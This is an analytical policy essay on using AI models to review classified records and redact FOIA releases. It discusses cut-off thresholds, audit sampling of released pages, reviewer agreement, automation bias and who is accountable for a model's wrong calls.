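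The State Department has the clearest figures. Charlston put its reviewers' limit at eight million pages a year. They were reviewing over 100,000 cables annually and would need to review more than 650,000 a year by 2030. The electronic records in presidential libraries are a bigger problem. By Charlston's conversion, a terabyte is about 6.5 million pages, so the Obama library's 250 terabytes are about 1.6 billion pages, which would take the State Department around 200 years to read. It won't have to read them all, since many are not classified or have nothing to do with diplomacy, but even a twentieth would take ten years.

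FOIA offices have a similar problem and fewer people to handle it. Agencies received a record 1.7 million requests in fiscal 2025, a million more than a decade earlier, and the backlog also reached a record. These figures come from the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier*, by Adam Marshall, a lawyer who has litigated requests for journalists for more than a decade. Simple requests to the Department of Education took 171 days on average, though the law requires an answer within 20 working days. Many reporters no longer use FOIA for work with a shorter deadline than a book's.

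AI is also adding to the load. David Cuillier, a University of Florida researcher, concluded that 29% of the requests the Education Department received in July 2026 were written at least partly with AI, up from almost none before 2025. Companies that sell leads to government suppliers also file requests in bulk. One of them, NationGraph, claims to send about 10,000 a day, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports AI Is Flooding Public Records Offices With Requests* (2026). At that rate, it would send more than twice as many requests in a year as the whole federal government received, though many go to towns and states. These companies may file even more requests if agencies answer faster.

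The strongest part of the argument concerns what happens without a model. Because the 25-year rule applies even to records that nobody has read, Stehle and colleagues describe a failure to finish reviewing on time as a risk to national security. If reviewers can read only 100,000 of 650,000 cables, a model that misses one sensitive cable in six should be compared with leaving the other 550,000 unchecked. The department could instead withhold the unread cables until someone reviews them, which would protect the secrets but keep historians waiting for decades.

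The volume of documents is a reason to want help, but it doesn't prove that a particular tool is good enough. More documents also mean more mistakes. At a conference in 2024, a panel on AI and secrecy agreed that the government and the public would have to accept some errors. According to the account in the declassification board's report, even "six sigma" accuracy, conventionally 3.4 errors per million, might produce thousands of declassification errors a year. Reaching that many errors would take several hundred million decisions. The State Department's reviewers disagreed with about 5,000 clearances per million, and at that rate 650,000 cables would produce over 3,000 disputed releases.

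Agencies can also reduce the work without AI. Before it started using the model, the State Department had stopped reviewing certain types of information and changed how it reviewed paper records, which more than doubled the reviewers' output. Charlston argues that such gains can't keep up with the workload. That is probably right about the cables, since doubling the output would still leave a workload about three times too large. But these gains would leave much less for a model to do, as would classifying fewer documents.

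### Faster at withholding

Critics of the FOIA tools worry that agencies will use the speed to hide more. Cuillier told the Post that AI could give the government "a very powerful tool for secrecy". This is a prediction, since nobody has yet published a comparison of how much an agency withheld before and after adopting one of these tools, but it could plausibly come true without anyone intending it.

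An analyst redacting by hand has to find each passage, mark it and note the exemption, so a tired analyst has some reason to leave a harmless line unredacted. The new tools mark the redactions before the analyst reviews the page. Keeping a redaction then takes no effort, and most requesters will never know that the analyst could have removed it. Removing it means deciding that the software was wrong and accepting the blame if the line turns out to matter.

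The State Department avoided some of this by requiring someone to read a cable before keeping it secret, while allowing releases based on the model's score alone. That rule suits 25-year-old cables, 98% of which turned out to be safe to release. It would be reckless for medical files at HHS, where a single missed name can do lasting harm to a patient. An office there could instead require analysts to give a written reason for each redaction they keep in a policy memo, while letting the software hide phone numbers without one.

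Requesters benefit from speed too. A journalist who gets most of a file in three weeks may be better off than one who gets slightly more of it after the story is over. Marshall would test each use of AI by whether it helps agencies disclose as much non-exempt information as possible, as quickly as possible. HHS can already show that it is fast. To show that it also discloses as much as possible, it would have to count the non-exempt lines its software blacked out.

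## How can the errors be found and measured?

HHS would have to search for the harmless lines its software blacked out, because hardly anyone outside the department can spot them. If an agency releases a secret by mistake, a reader, another agency or an auditor may notice, as happened with the records on the National Archives' shelves. But a requester who receives a redacted page can't tell whether the black box covers an informant's name or harmless text. An agency that adjusts its model only when somebody complains will therefore hear mostly about secrets it released, and will adjust the model to black out more and more.

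It won't hear about every miss either, since a foreign intelligence service that finds one has good reason to keep quiet.

### Choosing the cut-off

Suppose a model gives each page a probability *p* of being sensitive. By the same arithmetic that defenders of cautious classification can use, withholding the page has the lower expected cost when

*p* > cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss).

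Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, points out that only the ratio between the costs of the two errors affects the decision. If a miss costs 20 times as much as a false alarm, the cut-off for withholding a page is a 1 in 21 chance of harm, or about 4.8%, so the model will withhold some pages that are 95% likely to be harmless. A ratio of 5 gives a cut-off of about 17%.

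Whoever enters the ratio of 20 into the software is setting the agency's disclosure policy. A cut-off of 4.8% is hard to reconcile with the order's rule that significant doubt counts against classifying, so the agency should at least publish and justify the ratio.

Developers can also choose a ratio without realising it. Larooij and Graus ranked their methods partly by F2, which favours recall. Flagging one more sentence raises a program's F2 only if the sentence's probability of being deliberative is more than a fifth of the program's current F2. At Qwen's best F2, 0.731, the cut-off is about 15%, which is equivalent to counting a miss as about six times as bad as a false alarm. For F1, the probability must be more than half the current score, so Qwen's best F1 of 0.65 gives a cut-off of about 32% and a ratio of only two to one.

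One ratio won't suit a whole archive. In Elkan's example, a bank that has to cover fraudulent card payments may be right to refuse a large payment that is probably legitimate, because the possible loss grows with the amount. Similarly, a page that may name a living informant needs a lower cut-off than a page about an old travel budget.

The formula also needs a true probability, and a model's score may not be one. Suppose developers trained a model on a collection in which half the pages were sensitive, and it gives a new page a score of 30%. If only 2% of the pages in the agency's archive are sensitive, and the two collections are otherwise alike, Elkan's correction for the difference amounts to

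new odds = old odds × archive odds ÷ training odds = (0.30 ÷ 0.70) × (0.02 ÷ 0.98) ÷ 1 ≈ 0.009.

The page's real chance of being sensitive is under 1%. With a cut-off of 4.8%, the agency would withhold the page based on the raw score but release it based on the corrected one.

An agency can also pay someone to read the page. If the reader is always right, the agency should release a page unread only when *p*, the probability that it is sensitive, is below the cost of reading divided by the cost of a miss. It should withhold a page unread only when *p* is above 1 minus the cost of reading divided by the cost of a false alarm. If a false alarm costs 1, a miss 20 and a reading 0.2, a person should read every page with *p* between 1% and 80%. The State Department released cables that scored below 0.10 without having anyone read them. If those scores were true probabilities, that would make sense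 only if a miss cost at most ten times as much as reading a cable.

### Sampling what the model released

Suppose a model sorts a million pages, releasing 900,000 and withholding 100,000. Reviewers who check only the withheld pages will learn nothing about the sensitive pages it released by mistake. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) proves this for any filter that sets some items aside for review. For example, two archives could have identical withheld pages, while the released pages are all harmless in one and all secret in the other. A reviewer who reads only the withheld pages can't tell the two archives apart.

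Auditors therefore have to read a random sample of the released pages. If a share *q* of those pages is sensitive, the chance that *n* random pages include none of them is (1 − *q*)^*n*. Setting that chance to 5% gives the largest share that a clean sample leaves plausible:

*q* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3 ÷ *n*.

If auditors read 3,000 pages and find no misses, they can be 95% confident that the miss rate is below about 0.1%. But 0.1% of 900,000 is 900 pages, and tighter limits quickly become expensive:

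| Number of sensitive pages to rule out among 900,000 | Random pages to read, all harmless |
|---|---|
| 900 or more | about 3,000 |
| 90 or more | about 29,500 |
| 9 or more | about 255,000 |
| even one | 855,000 |

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari show that no other way of choosing pages can do much better unless it assumes something about where the secrets are. If auditors find misses, the limit rises. For example, the State Department's reviewers disputed about ten of the 2,037 cleared cables they checked. By the same kind of calculation, up to 0.83% of the cleared cables could have been disputable, or about 800 of the 97,000 that nobody read.

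A model can have a low miss rate but poor recall if few of the pages were sensitive. To estimate recall, auditors must sample the withheld pages too, which also reveals false alarms. Suppose they read 400 of the 100,000 withheld pages and judge 120 harmless. The model has then withheld about 30,000 harmless pages, give or take 4,500. The other 70,000 or so were properly withheld, so recall would be above 98% even if the model missed 900 sensitive pages. If only 900 of the withheld pages were sensitive, the same clean sample of released pages would be compatible with a recall of 50%.

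Lawyers face a similar problem when they search a company's files for documents relevant to a lawsuit. They call the share of unreviewed documents that are relevant *elusion*. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes lawyers' "odd fixation" on samples of 2,399 documents, which estimate elusion to within two percentage points. That margin would be far too wide for secrets, since two per cent of 900,000 pages is 18,000 pages.

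Samples of this size give even less precise estimates of recall. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (Grossman and Cormack, 2021) warns that the real margin of error is several times larger than the advertised one. If 1% of a collection is sensitive, a sample of 2,400 documents will contain only about 24 sensitive ones. A model that caught 18 of them would have an estimated recall of 75%, with a margin of error of about 17 points either way.

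Grossman and Cormack also insist on measuring the whole process instead of only the software. In their example, a keyword search finds 70% of the relevant documents, a program keeps 80% of those, and human reviewers recognise 75% of the relevant ones that remain. Overall recall is therefore 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 42%. If a FOIA tool catches 90% of the exempt passages and analysts confirm 90% of its correct redactions, 19% of the exempt passages will be released unless the analysts catch some that the tool missed. Auditors should therefore sample the pages as the public will receive them.

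Developers will want to use any misses the auditors find to improve the model. That is sensible, but the agency then needs to test the new version on a fresh sample, because a model adjusted to correct its errors on those pages will do well on them.

### When the answer key is wrong

These limits assume that auditors recognise every sensitive page they read. If they recognise only 80% of them, a clean sample of 3,000 pages is compatible with up to about 1,125 misses instead of 900.

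Mistaken labels also distort a model's test score. Suppose each page is either sensitive or harmless, reviewers label 85% of the pages correctly, and the model's errors are unrelated to theirs. A perfect model will disagree with every wrong label and score 85%. A model that is right 90% of the time will match a label when both are right or both are wrong:

score = (0.90 × 0.85) + (0.10 × 0.15) = 78%.

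If the agency has a good estimate *r* of the labels' accuracy, it can work backwards:

true accuracy = (score + *r* − 1) ÷ (2*r* − 1) = (0.78 + 0.85 − 1) ÷ 0.70 = 90%.

This correction fails if the model makes the same mistakes as the reviewers, which is likely if it learned from their old decisions. A program that copied the reviewers exactly would be right only 85% of the time, but it would score 100% on the test and rank above a perfect model.

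A similar correction can help when the agency uses a second model as the auditor. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of AI reviews of scientific papers, used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of comments were similar. On 164 test pairs, GPT-5.4 had a recall of 87.1% and a *specificity*, the share of negative cases it correctly rejected, of 96.8%. The researchers used those figures to adjust their results:

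true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (recall + specificity − 1).

If an AI auditor with the same error rates flagged 5% of an agency's released pages, the formula would give an estimate of about 2.1% for the true share of sensitive pages. But if the auditor's specificity were actually 95% rather than 96.8%, the estimate would be zero, and a test of 164 cases is too small to reliably distinguish the two. If only one page in a thousand were a real miss, the auditor would raise more than 30 false alarms for each miss it found, and a person would still have to check them.

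### How far reviewers agree

An agency has to compare its reviewers' judgments with one another because it can't compare them with the truth. In *blind double review*, two people judge the same page without seeing each other's answer or the model's. Grossman and Cormack liken reviewers who know the earlier answer to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from people, and failed when the questioner didn't know the answer.

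Legal reviewers often disagree about which documents are relevant. A common measure of agreement is overlap, the number of documents that both reviewers marked relevant divided by the number that at least one did. Losey, an employment lawyer, cites an earlier study in which the overlap was 45% between two retired intelligence officers and about 30% among three. In another study, with contract lawyers, the overlap was 16%.

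Losey also tested his own consistency by searching the same 699,082 Enron emails and attachments twice, about seven months apart. Among the documents he read both times, leaving out duplicates, he marked 274 relevant at least once and 211 both times, an overlap of 77%. He changed 31 documents to relevant and 32 to irrelevant. He also reported 98% agreement, which is higher because it includes the roughly 3,000 documents he rejected both times. Kappa, which allows for agreement by chance, is about 0.86 on his figures. It was 0.67 for the two FOIA lawyers and 0.55 in a British study in which two experts reviewed each of 150 government documents for sensitivity.

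Losey blamed most of the disagreement in the earlier studies on human error. Ellen Voorhees, who had run the study of intelligence officers, replied that most of it was difference of opinion. Each officer had used their own idea of relevance, so when two disagreed, she had no basis for calling either one wrong. But in a lawsuit, the lead attorney decides what counts as relevant, and a reviewer who departs from that decision has made an error.

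Voorhees's distinction applies to classification too. Someone who contradicts a clear entry in a classification guide has made an error, because an authorized official has already decided the question. When two original classifiers disagree about the radar memo's ferry paragraph, neither is necessarily wrong. An agency should separate these two kinds of case when it scores a model, because only the first has an established correct answer.

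Using more reviewers can improve the answer key. According to Grossman and Cormack, one expert scored against another would be expected to reach about 65% recall and precision, while the majority view of three experts might reach 75% on both. A model that scores 65% against a single expert may therefore be as good as a second expert.

The agency can save effort by bringing in a third reviewer only when the first two disagree. If each is right 85% of the time and their errors are independent, then

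share of labels that are right = 0.85² + (2 × 0.85 × 0.15 × 0.85) ≈ 94%.

About a quarter of the pages would need a third reading. The method can't help when the first two reviewers make the same mistake, which would happen with about 2% of pages, or more if both had the same poor training.

Reviewers can also discuss their disagreements, as the two FOIA lawyers did, settling all 75. Baron and colleagues report that the second lawyer changed 15 marks and Baron changed 60, so Baron's first marks matched the agreed answers 87% of the time and the second lawyer's matched 97%. The second lawyer may have been more accurate or just more persuasive. On questions that courts haven't settled, such as talking points, an agreed answer is only the agency's own convention, so the agency should report the model's results on those pages separately.

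### Tests that change one thing

An agency can test a model without an agreed answer for each page by changing one detail that shouldn't matter and checking whether the model's decision changes. It could send the same request for the radar memo from a sergeant and from a general with the same task and clearance. It could also add a false (S) to the paragraph about the car park, or delete the true one from the paragraph about the lighthouse, to see whether the model is relying on the marking.

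Models sometimes give different answers to identical questions, so testers also have to measure how often this happens. If 4% of answers change when testers repeat a request exactly, and 11% change when they alter only the requester's rank, rank probably accounts for about seven percentage points of the 11%.

Testers should also change details that do matter. For example, Baker should have access to the paragraph about the ferry while assigned to the repair, but not after moving to the payroll office. Without such cases, a model that refused every request would pass the test.

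Another method is to plant pages with known answers among the real ones. If a model catches 190 of 200 planted secrets, its recall on pages of that kind is probably between 91% and 98%. Planting also tests the people who check the model, if they don't know which pages are planted. The agency should invent the secrets, so that a missed one does no harm, and must remove them before release. The main weakness is that testers can plant only the kinds of secret they think of.

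The agency should repeat all these tests whenever it changes the model or its instructions. In Larooij and Graus's experiment, Qwen's recall ranged from 40% to 80% depending only on how they set up the question, so editing the instructions can matter as much as changing the model. Before switching, the agency can run both versions on the same million pages and list the pages where their results differ. Reviewers can then check only those, perhaps a few thousand pages, but they will miss the mistakes that both versions make.

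### Learning from appeals

Outsiders can expose false alarms through appeals. In fiscal 2024, the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel at least partly overturned most of the refusals it ruled on, but those cases are too unusual to give an error rate for refusals in general.

Comparing reversal rates would be more useful. If the panel overturned 60% of the appealed refusals that officials made with a model's help and 40% of those they made without it, the model would probably be leading officials to withhold too much. The comparison would be fair only if the records were similar and from the same period, and if requesters chose which refusals to appeal in much the same way for both groups.

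FOIA appeals need similar care. Baron and colleagues explain that reviewers who are short of time often decide on whole documents at first, and that on appeal a different reviewer, often a lawyer, goes through them paragraph by paragraph. Some reversals will therefore reflect a closer reading rather than a different view of the law.

Each reversal can also help the agency find similar errors. If the panel releases a paragraph about an obsolete radar, the agency can search its archive for similar paragraphs that the model withheld. But appeals can take years, by which time the agency may have replaced the model. Appeals also miss pages that the agency released by mistake, because nobody appeals against those.

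### When reviewers see the model's answer

Agencies usually promise that a person will check the model's work. The check helps only if the person can disagree with the model when it is wrong. *Automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion instead of checking it, can keep reviewers from doing so.

In *How the Accuracy and Confidence of Sensitivity Classification Affects Digital Sensitivity Review* (2020), McDonald, Macdonald and Ounis asked eight people to look for personal information and material about international relations in real British government documents. The participants knew about politics and freedom of information law but were not professional reviewers. Each read 20 documents with no predictions, 20 with predictions from a simulated classifier of moderate accuracy, and 20 with predictions that always matched an expert's label. Each batch of 20 contained five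 sensitive documents.

| | No predictions | Middling classifier | Perfect classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive documents caught | 32.5% | 57.5% | 85% |
| Harmless documents cleared | 68% | 80% | 77% |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Words read per minute | 151 | 260 | 244 |

Without help, the participants did no better than chance. Seeing a classifier's predictions made them much faster and more accurate, which is a good argument for using a model to help inexperienced staff. But the middling classifier had a balanced accuracy of 0.70 by itself, so the people checking it added nothing on average. With the perfect classifier, they overruled enough correct predictions to lower the balanced accuracy to 0.80. Some of those objections may have been justified, because only one expert had labelled each document.

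McDonald and colleagues found hints of automation bias. They had assigned the classifier's confidence scores at random, apart from checking that they looked credible, but participants still tended to agree with the classifier more when its score was higher. They did so even though they had to comment on each decision and highlight any sensitive text, which should have discouraged them from agreeing without reading. Eight participants were too few to establish differences between the individual confidence levels. Experts might resist wrong suggestions better, but we can't tell from this study.

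*Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (2026) gives a clearer warning, from a different field, that people may accept a model's findings too readily. Five people reviewed AI-generated video advertisements with a model's findings on the screen. They accepted 75% of its findings about errors in the products shown, but labels made without the findings in view supported only 46%. Automation bias may not explain the whole gap, because the findings may have helped the reviewers notice real faults that people labelling without them missed.

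Seeing the model's findings also made the reviewers' markings more alike. One reviewer marked far fewer scenes than a colleague when working without the model, but came close to the others' average when its findings were visible. An agency might mistake this agreement for accuracy when the reviewers are only following the same suggestions. Agreement statistics are therefore informative only if the reviewers work without seeing the model's findings.

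To measure the bias, an agency could show the model's predictions to a random half of its reviewers. Suppose the model labels 100 sensitive pages harmless. If the reviewers who see those predictions clear 40 of the pages and the other reviewers clear 25, the predictions caused about 15 extra misses. The agency could do the same with harmless pages that the model labeled sensitive.

Blind reading is slow. At the unaided speed in the British study, one person would need about 100 hours to read 3,000 pages of 300 words each. But an agency needs some blind decisions for training classifiers as well as for audits. *The FACTS of Technology-Assisted Sensitivity Review* (2019) describes classifiers that learn from a reviewer's decisions during the review, and without blind decisions they would learn partly from their own predictions.

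### One mistake across a whole archive

Different people reviewing an archive make different mistakes. If many reviewers each miss 1% of sensitive pages for unrelated reasons, a file of 1,000 sensitive pages will contain about ten misses, and very rarely more than 20. A single model with a 1% miss rate across the archive might miss none of the pages in that file or nearly all of them, because the same weakness affects every similar page.

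For example, a model might fail to work out distances from landmarks. It would then release the paragraph about the lighthouse and every other memo that reveals a radar's range by mentioning a pier, a buoy or a church. A foreign analyst who noticed one of these could search for the rest.

A random sample of pages still gives a valid limit on the total number of misses, even if they cluster in this way. But if auditors find no misses in a sample of 3,000 pages, 900 could remain elsewhere that all concern the same radar programme, which would be much worse than 900 scattered ones. Auditors should therefore also test each important kind of secret separately. If a model catches all 300 planted examples of one kind, its miss rate for examples like those is probably below 1%. Auditors must also draw the pages for the random sample individually. If they pick 100 whole files of 30 pages each, finding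 no misses may show little except that fewer than 3% of files contain one.

A second model can catch secrets that the first one misses, but it helps less if both tend to make the same mistakes. If each model misses 10% of secrets and their errors are unrelated, only 1% of secrets will be missed by both. If they learned from the same past decisions and have the same gaps, that figure could be nearly 10%.

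Repeated errors are easier to correct once someone finds them. The agency can search for similar pages, change the model or its instructions, and process the archive again in hours. It can withhold pages it hasn't yet released and restore lines it wrongly blacked out, but it can't recall a secret that someone has already copied.

### Using the model's reasons

A language model can give a reason for each decision, which may save an auditor time. If the model cites a particular entry in the classification guide and quotes the sentence that reveals the protected fact, the auditor can check both, but a reason such as "could harm national security" is too vague to check.

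Larooij and Graus caution that models' explanations are plausible but not necessarily correct. An explanation is also generated text, and it may not describe what caused the decision. A model might withhold a page because of an (S) in the margin and then give a sentence about radar range as the reason. A well-written reason could also make a busy reviewer less likely to look further.

Auditors can test a model's stated reason for withholding a paragraph by editing the document. If the stated reason is that the lighthouse reveals the radar's range, they can replace the lighthouse with "a landmark" and run the model again. If the model still withholds the paragraph, either the explanation left out another reason or the stated reason wasn't the real one. The auditors can then remove other details one at a time until the decision changes.

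## Who answers for a wrong call?

When auditors find a wrong decision, the agency can correct it, but someone also has to answer for it. That can mean explaining the decision, reversing it or accepting a penalty, and a different person may be responsible for each. The American rules were written on the assumption that a person would make every decision. On paper, they still work fairly well when a person approves a model's suggestion, but much less well when no one reviews the model's decision.

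### Whose name is on it

Under the Obama administration's order, an agency that delegates original classification authority must identify the official by name or position and make that information available to ISOO's director. The official generally can't delegate the authority further. Officials who miss the yearly training lose the authority until they complete it, unless the agency grants a waiver.

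Suppose a model proposes marking the radar memo's ferry paragraph Secret, and an official with the authority approves. The decision is legally the official's, and the official must be able to describe the expected damage, not just cite the model's score. If the software applies the marking without anyone reviewing it, there is no valid original classification, because no one with the authority made the decision. Colleagues will still treat the paragraph as Secret, since they can't tell from the marking whether a person considered it.

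If a model marks the lighthouse paragraph and the engineer accepts the marking, the engineer is the derivative classifier, and the document must identify the engineer. The engineer can defend the marking by citing the guide, which an official with original authority must have approved personally and in writing. If the software works alone, the agency has to choose whose identifier to use. It could enter the system administrator's, but the administrator may never have seen the memo and may know nothing about radar.

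Old records are different because the 25-year rule lets them become public without anyone reading them. So the State Department didn't need a reviewer's name on each of the 97,000 cables from 1998 that it declassified unread. If one of those cables contained a secret, the people to question would be those who chose the cut-off score and the sample size.

Need-to-know decisions leave the least evidence of who made them. An engineer who shows Baker a paragraph doesn't normally sign anything explaining why Baker needed it. If an assistant reveals the radar's range to Baker by mistake, the agency could blame the administrator who set the permissions, the official who approved the assistant, or Baker for asking. But the assistant's logs could at least record what it disclosed, to whom and for what stated purpose, while a conversation between two engineers usually leaves less of a record.

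### When a mistake is punishable

Under the order, people who knowingly, wilfully or negligently disclose classified information to someone unauthorised, or classify information against the rules, can face penalties ranging from a reprimand to dismissal. Agencies must also remove classification authority from anyone who shows reckless disregard or a pattern of error.

A person who approves a model's bad suggestion will rarely know it is bad, so the question will usually be whether they were negligent. Suppose an engineer used to mark 200 paragraphs a year and got 10% wrong, which is 20 errors. With a model's help, the engineer marks 5,000 and gets 2% wrong, which is 100 errors. An inspector who only counts errors will see a pattern, even though the error rate has fallen sharply. Many of the 100 errors may come from a single weakness in the model, such as trouble working out distances from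 landmarks. If the agency knew about that weakness and didn't warn the engineer, it would be unfair to punish the engineer for those errors.

Officials are almost never penalized for overclassification, so one who approves too many Secret markings risks very little. Goitein and Shapiro proposed that officials explain each classification decision on a short electronic form, which auditors could check. The form would be much less useful if a model filled it in. Goitein and Shapiro also proposed a "hold harmless" rule to protect derivative classifiers who leave ambiguous information unclassified. That rule would let people who work with a model reject a doubtful Secret marking without risking their careers.

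### Getting a decision reversed

The order encourages people with authorised access to challenge markings they believe in good faith are wrong. Agencies must offer them an impartial review, protect them from retribution and tell them they can appeal to the interagency panel. ISOO's director can also require an agency to declassify information it classified in violation of the order. The agency can appeal to the President, and the information stays classified until the appeal is decided.

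A challenge to a marking that no person had considered should be easy to win, since nobody at the agency could have described the damage from disclosure when the decision was made. But if software has marked half a million emails, a successful challenge corrects only one of them. The panel already has a long backlog and couldn't review the rest individually. Agencies that use a model would need to search for similar markings whenever a challenge succeeds.

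FOIA gives people outside the government a stronger tool. An agency that refuses a request must name the people responsible for the refusal, and the requester can sue. Ryan Mulvey's *Restoring Judicial Review Under the Freedom of Information Act* (Knight First Amendment Institute, September 2026) explains that judges are supposed to decide the matter afresh, with the burden of proof on the agency. The judge therefore considers whether the exemption applies, and the agency can't defend a redaction just by saying that a model flagged it. But a redaction that a model proposed for a bad reason can survive if a government lawyer later finds a valid justification.

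The test that Congress added to the Freedom of Information Act in 2016 requires the agency itself to reasonably foresee harm from release. This may be harder to show afterwards if nobody considered a passage before withholding it, because the agency's lawyers would have to argue that a model's score counts as foresight.

Agencies usually defend their refusals with a signed declaration and a *Vaughn index*, a list that describes each withheld record and gives the exemptions claimed. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the Office of the National Cyber Director told the group Protect Democracy that it was withholding all 60 pages it had found about a voluntary scheme for reviewing AI models before release. One entry in the index covers a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models",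 withheld under three exemptions. A model could draft thousands of similar entries in minutes, though nothing suggests that software made the decisions in this case.

According to Mulvey, judges often accept agencies' declarations uncritically, and requesters rarely have the facts to contradict them. Foster (2026) finds that, before cases reach court, many agencies fall short of FOIA's requirement to give reasons for withholding information. Coyle (2026) writes in *AI Meets FOIA Law* that an AI-run process would have to provide, among other things, traceable steps, an account of the search, reasons for withholding and a way for people to check the results. A model could easily supply more reasons than agencies do now, but a judge who accepts them uncritically won't discover whether they influenced the model's choice.

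Under FOIA, an independent federal office must consider disciplining the employee primarily responsible for withholding records if a judge orders their release, awards the requester legal costs and finds that staff may have acted arbitrarily. Judges very rarely make that finding, and using a model would make it harder to identify the employee responsible.

Mistaken releases seldom reach court, because requesters don't complain about getting too much. A patient whose medical file HHS released could sue the agency under the Privacy Act, but to win damages, the patient would normally have to show that the agency acted intentionally or wilfully. Missing a single name probably wouldn't meet that standard, but using a tool that the agency knew was missing names might.

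### What the 2026 rules cover

ISOO's March 2026 notice covers which AI systems may receive protected information. It draws on the part of the order about safeguarding secrets and doesn't address whether a model may decide that something is secret. But ISOO reminds agencies that their AI systems must comply with the order, so the requirement for a named individual with authority still applies.

In the notice, ISOO distinguishes *closed* systems, which behave the same way until an administrator changes them, from *open* ones, which may adapt as people use them. ISOO drew this distinction mainly for security, but it is also useful for accountability. If an agency has kept a closed model, investigators can rerun it on a disputed page and get much the same result, apart from any random variation, which they can't do with a model that has since adapted.

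In June, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which orders military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. Under its accountability section, commanders and agency heads "remain responsible and accountable" for meeting obligations concerning civil liberties, privacy, free speech, ideological bias and unlawful surveillance. The section doesn't mention wrong classification decisions, but an agency head who used AI to hide unlawful surveillance could hardly claim to be meeting those obligations.

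The memorandum also creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the privacy advocacy group EPIC, dismisses the memorandum's references to constitutional rights and privacy law as "lip service". Trump gave officials 90 days to write both a governance policy for AI in national security systems, including reporting requirements, and a classified annex. Either could include rules on who answers for a model's mistakes, but the public won't be able to read any in the annex.

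For other government systems, the main document is M-25-21, a 2025 memo from the Office of Management and Budget. It requires extra precautions for "high-impact" AI and lists uses that agencies should presume are high-impact. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Adam Marshall points out that FOIA processing isn't on the list and calls the omission a mistake. An agency could still decide that its redaction tool is high-impact, but it doesn't have to presume so. In 2024 part of the federal FOIA Advisory Committee, on which Marshall served, asked the Justice Department for guidance on AI in FOIA work. The department had issued none by September 2026.

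Some agencies have written their own policies. The Department of the Interior (2026), which uses Microsoft's tools for redaction, makes every employee responsible for understanding how to use generative AI safely. Together, that policy and NSPM-11 assign duties to employees and agency heads. The people between them, who choose the model, write its instructions and set its cut-off, probably have more influence over its errors than either.

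### What the agency has to keep

Nobody can explain a decision later if the agency has thrown away the evidence. The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, issued in August 2026, says that using an AI tool doesn't in itself create a federal record. A prompt or an answer may become one if staff rely on it in a decision, share it or save it in an agency system for official work. Answers that nobody uses and notes that employees keep for their own convenience are probably not records. A log of everything staff do with the tool becomes a record only if the agency uses it for official business, such as an investigation.

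By those tests, a redaction that a model suggests and an analyst accepts is probably a record, because the analyst relied on it. But agencies may destroy an *intermediary record*, one that staff use to create a later record, as soon as the later one exists. An agency could plausibly put the model's marked-up draft in this category and delete it once the analyst had approved the final version. Without the draft, nobody could find out which redactions the model had suggested or how many the analyst had removed, so nobody could distinguish a careful analyst from one who had accepted every suggestion.

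The National Archives gives the example of an agency deciding that staff must keep the prompts they used to search for records under FOIA, because it may have to describe the search in court. The same reasoning applies at least as strongly to the instructions a model followed when redacting, but each agency decides whether to keep them. Commercial software that an agency hasn't significantly modified isn't a record. Unless the agency makes other arrangements, the vendor may have retired the version that made a disputed decision by the time a judge asks about it.

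Ramzanali and Mullins (2026) object in *Federal Employees’ AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances* that agencies shield their decisions from oversight if they don't record their AI interactions. These interactions are numerous. In *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says*, Will (2026) quotes an official's figure of more than 3.4 million government users in May under a set of discounted AI deals.

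The best argument against keeping logs is that most of what analysts type is trivial, and that a log of a model's work on secret documents would itself be full of secrets. Those are good reasons to discard abandoned research questions, but weak ones for discarding the record of which version of the model was used, what it suggested and what the analyst changed for each withheld passage. That record would take up little space and wouldn't need to repeat the passage.

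### Sorting the tasks by risk

Marshall would first rate each part of FOIA work by how likely a mistake is and how much harm it would do, a definition of risk taken from the European Union's AI Act. Acknowledging a request, telling the requester when to expect an answer, sorting files and removing duplicates are low-risk because AI does them well and errors do little harm. The decisions at the core of FOIA, such as what to withhold, are high-risk. The most severe risks would need safeguards, and Marshall thinks there are some things agencies should never do.

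Agencies could adopt this approach now. Some people who want more openness also favour starting small, and Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *AI and FOIA* recommends beginning with relatively low-risk pilots.

However, a clerical task can decide what a requester gets. A program that removes duplicates may treat two copies of a memo as identical and discard the one with the secretary's handwritten objection in the margin. The requester would never learn that the objection existed. Some withholding decisions, on the other hand, are easy, such as hiding a Social Security number. Marshall could answer that agencies should divide the tasks more finely. Marshall could also point to the second half of the proposal, testing whether each tool increases and speeds up disclosure, which would reveal some of these mistakes. But the tests would have to include near-duplicates, because a tool that wrongly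 discarded them would also appear to speed up disclosure.

### A signature on every page

The order reflects the stricter view that a named official must answer for every decision. A named official can explain to a challenger what damage is expected, may know about the repair or the visiting navy that the memo doesn't mention, and has something to lose. Agencies appeal to this view whenever they promise that a person will review what their software recommends.

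The objection is that someone who approves thousands of outputs is responsible in name only. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a *moral crumple zone*. A car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash and protects the driver. Elish argues that in an automated system, the nearest human operator takes the blame and protects the technology, despite having little control over what happened.

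An analyst who had to approve all 13,089 pages of HHS's test batch in a 40-hour week would have 11 seconds for each page, or about one second for each redaction. Automation bias would make careful checking even less likely. If the analyst missed a name whose release caused harm, the department could still truthfully report that a trained employee had approved the page.

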